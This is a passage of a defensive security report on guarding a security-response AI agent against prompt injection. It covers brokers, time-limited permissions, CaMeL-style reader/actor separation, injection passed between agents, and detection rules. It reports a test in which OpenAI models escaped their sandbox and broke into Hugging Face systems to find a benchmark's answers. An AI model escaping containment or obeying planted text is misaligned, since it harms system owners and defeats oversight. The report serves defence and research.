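A cap on how many machines an agent can access per hour slows a hijacked agent. At five machines an hour, the agent would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to reach all 5,000. The same cap would stretch a genuine clean-up of 300 laptops to 60 hours, so a person has to be able to raise it.

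The cap is of little use if the first five machines are domain controllers, so the company also needs to exclude those, the administrators' laptops and the backup server. Switching off RTR for these machines would affect human responders too.

To restrict only the agent, the company could put a small program, often called a broker, between the agent and Falcon. The broker holds the real credential. When the agent tries to run a script, the broker looks up which machine the original alert names and blocks the script on any other. It can also check the script's hash, apply the cap and count approval requests. Eykholt and colleagues recommend this kind of control, which considers the context of each request, because an agent's role alone doesn't show whether an action belongs to its current task.

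The company has to write and maintain the broker, and an attacker who broke into it could do everything the credential allows. The broker also slows an investigation that leads to a second machine, because someone has to extend the permission.

An agent's credential should grant only the permissions its job requires. A tool list limits an agent only while it uses those tools, and a capable model may find another way. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to solve a cyber security benchmark. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the solution. OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and nobody had hijacked the models. But an agent that gets around its tool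 list still can't run scripts through the EDR platform if its credential lacks script permission.

CISA gives similar advice in its alert about the attack on Stryker. It recommends roles that limit both the actions an administrator can take and the devices those actions can affect. It also calls for a second administrator's approval, including for scripts. The recommendations are for Intune, but CISA says the principles apply to other endpoint management software. An organisation that applies them to its staff has little reason to exempt an agent.

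### Permission that expires

With short-lived elevation, an agent normally has read access and receives permission to run scripts only for a particular repair. The government guidance recommends such "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions.

Short-lived script permissions help most against stolen credentials. If the permission lasts only 15 minutes, someone who copies the agent's key on Monday can't use it to run scripts on Tuesday.

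Temporary permission does much less against planted text, because the agent asks for more access just after it has read the attacker's file. Fifteen minutes is also long enough to send a Falcon batch command to thousands of machines, or to reach all 12 domain controllers through Defender. The permission therefore has to be limited to one machine as well as to a short time. The company should also check for queued commands when the permission ends.

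Software can grant elevated permissions in seconds if the request matches an open alert, but if a person has to agree, elevation is as slow as any other approval gate.

### Keeping the reader apart from the actor

The safeguards described so far limit what a hijacked agent can do. Another approach is to build the agent so that the text it reads can't determine its actions.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, develops an idea Willison proposed in 2023. Its privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program that lists the steps. Its quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against the company's rules before making it.

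On the clerk's laptop, the program might list the processes, compute the suspicious file's hash and, if the hash is unknown, read the settings file. The quarantined model would then answer a question about the settings file. If that file contained an instruction to run a script on the payroll server, the script would not run, because the program has no step for it.

The attacker could still influence the answer. If the program closes an alert when the file seems harmless, planted text that makes the file seem harmless will get the alert closed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan, but it can affect which of the existing steps the software follows.

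According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, banking and travel, while an undefended agent solved 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance comparable to that of ordinary agents.

Later results are less encouraging about CaMeL's effect on task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents, each protected by CaMeL, on five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

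Most of the security improvement was in two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For a company using a strong model, the measured benefit was therefore small and the drawbacks substantial. But the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 isn't immune, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL is more valuable against those attacks because its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting them.

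Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its plan before seeing any data. This is a serious problem for security investigations, where one file often determines what to look at next. CaMeL probably suits routine alerts, which follow a known procedure, better than unusual ones.

Several related designs face the same difficulty. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and also has the model write the whole plan, including loops and branches, in advance. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares an agent's actions with those of a planner that receives no outside data. The paper reports a weakness when an action's details have to come from that data. In an investigation they often do, for example when a log shows which server the attacker contacted.

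### Passing work between agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent hands its work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three protected agents summarise data about job applicants and send it to a colleague. The first two agents treated an instruction hidden in the database as data, so it did no harm there. But the second agent included the instruction in its request to the third, which trusted the whole request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

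The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and none of the attacks in their tests succeeded after that. The change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. CrowdStrike's agents work in parallel and share a memory, so a customer may want to ask how CrowdStrike keeps instructions and data separate.

A simpler rule is to permanently remove an agent's dangerous tools as soon as it reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that this is sufficient under certain conditions. The proof covers injections that each ask for a single tool call, at times fixed in advance. It excludes models that decide when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's responses.

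Under this rule, the agent on the clerk's laptop would lose its script tool when it opened the settings file. A second agent that hadn't read the file would have to run any repair. This resembles the separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles in the government guidance.

The reader must not pass its own prose to the actuator, because the prose could carry the planted text. Instead, the reader could fill in a form with the alert number, the file's hash and the number of a stored script. An attacker might still cause the reader to pick the wrong script, but could not add a new one. A person would have to handle any repairs that don't fit the form.

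### Why a hijacked session looks normal in the logs

A company that accepts some of these risks needs a way to detect misuse. Splunk's *Windows Crowdstrike RTR Script Execution* is a ready-made rule that searches endpoint logs for signs of scripts run on Windows machines through RTR. Splunk warns that the rule will also flag maintenance scripts run by legitimate administrators.

The rule can't distinguish the two cases because the machine records the same events in both. RTR starts PowerShell in the same way whether an analyst chose the script or an attacker's text led the agent to run it. The name on the session doesn't help either, because the agent's credential is valid. The government guidance describes the same problem with confused deputies, whose audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

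Splunk's default settings reflect this uncertainty. The rule is off until a customer enables it, and a match adds a small amount to the machine's risk score without raising its own alert. Splunk suggests filtering out trusted users and approved scripts. If a company puts its agent on the trusted list, the filter will also hide what the agent does after it is hijacked.

The rule is also too slow to stop a fast attack. It runs once an hour and searches the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so it detects a script 10 to 70 minutes after the script runs. By then, a Falcon batch command could have reached every machine that was switched on.

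Context can separate the two cases better than the script event can. A monitoring program could raise an alert when:

- the agent opens a session on a machine that isn't in the alert it is investigating
- a script's hash doesn't match an approved version
- the agent contacts more machines in an hour than it normally does in a day

The first check would have caught a session on the payroll server, because the alert concerned the clerk's laptop. It would also raise a false alarm whenever an agent correctly followed an attacker from one machine to another, and an analyst would have to review each alarm. None of the checks would catch a false verdict about the clerk's laptop.

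CrowdStrike's falcon-mcp includes a module called Guardian that monitors AI agents' activity and tool use, which could supply some of this information. The monitoring program should have its own credential, and the investigation agent shouldn't be able to change the logs. The government agencies recommend denying agents access to log storage and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

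The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Stopping the model doesn't cancel live-response commands it has already sent, which may still be running or waiting for an offline machine to reconnect. The security team also has to revoke the agent's credential, end its open sessions and clear the queue, and it should practise these steps in advance.
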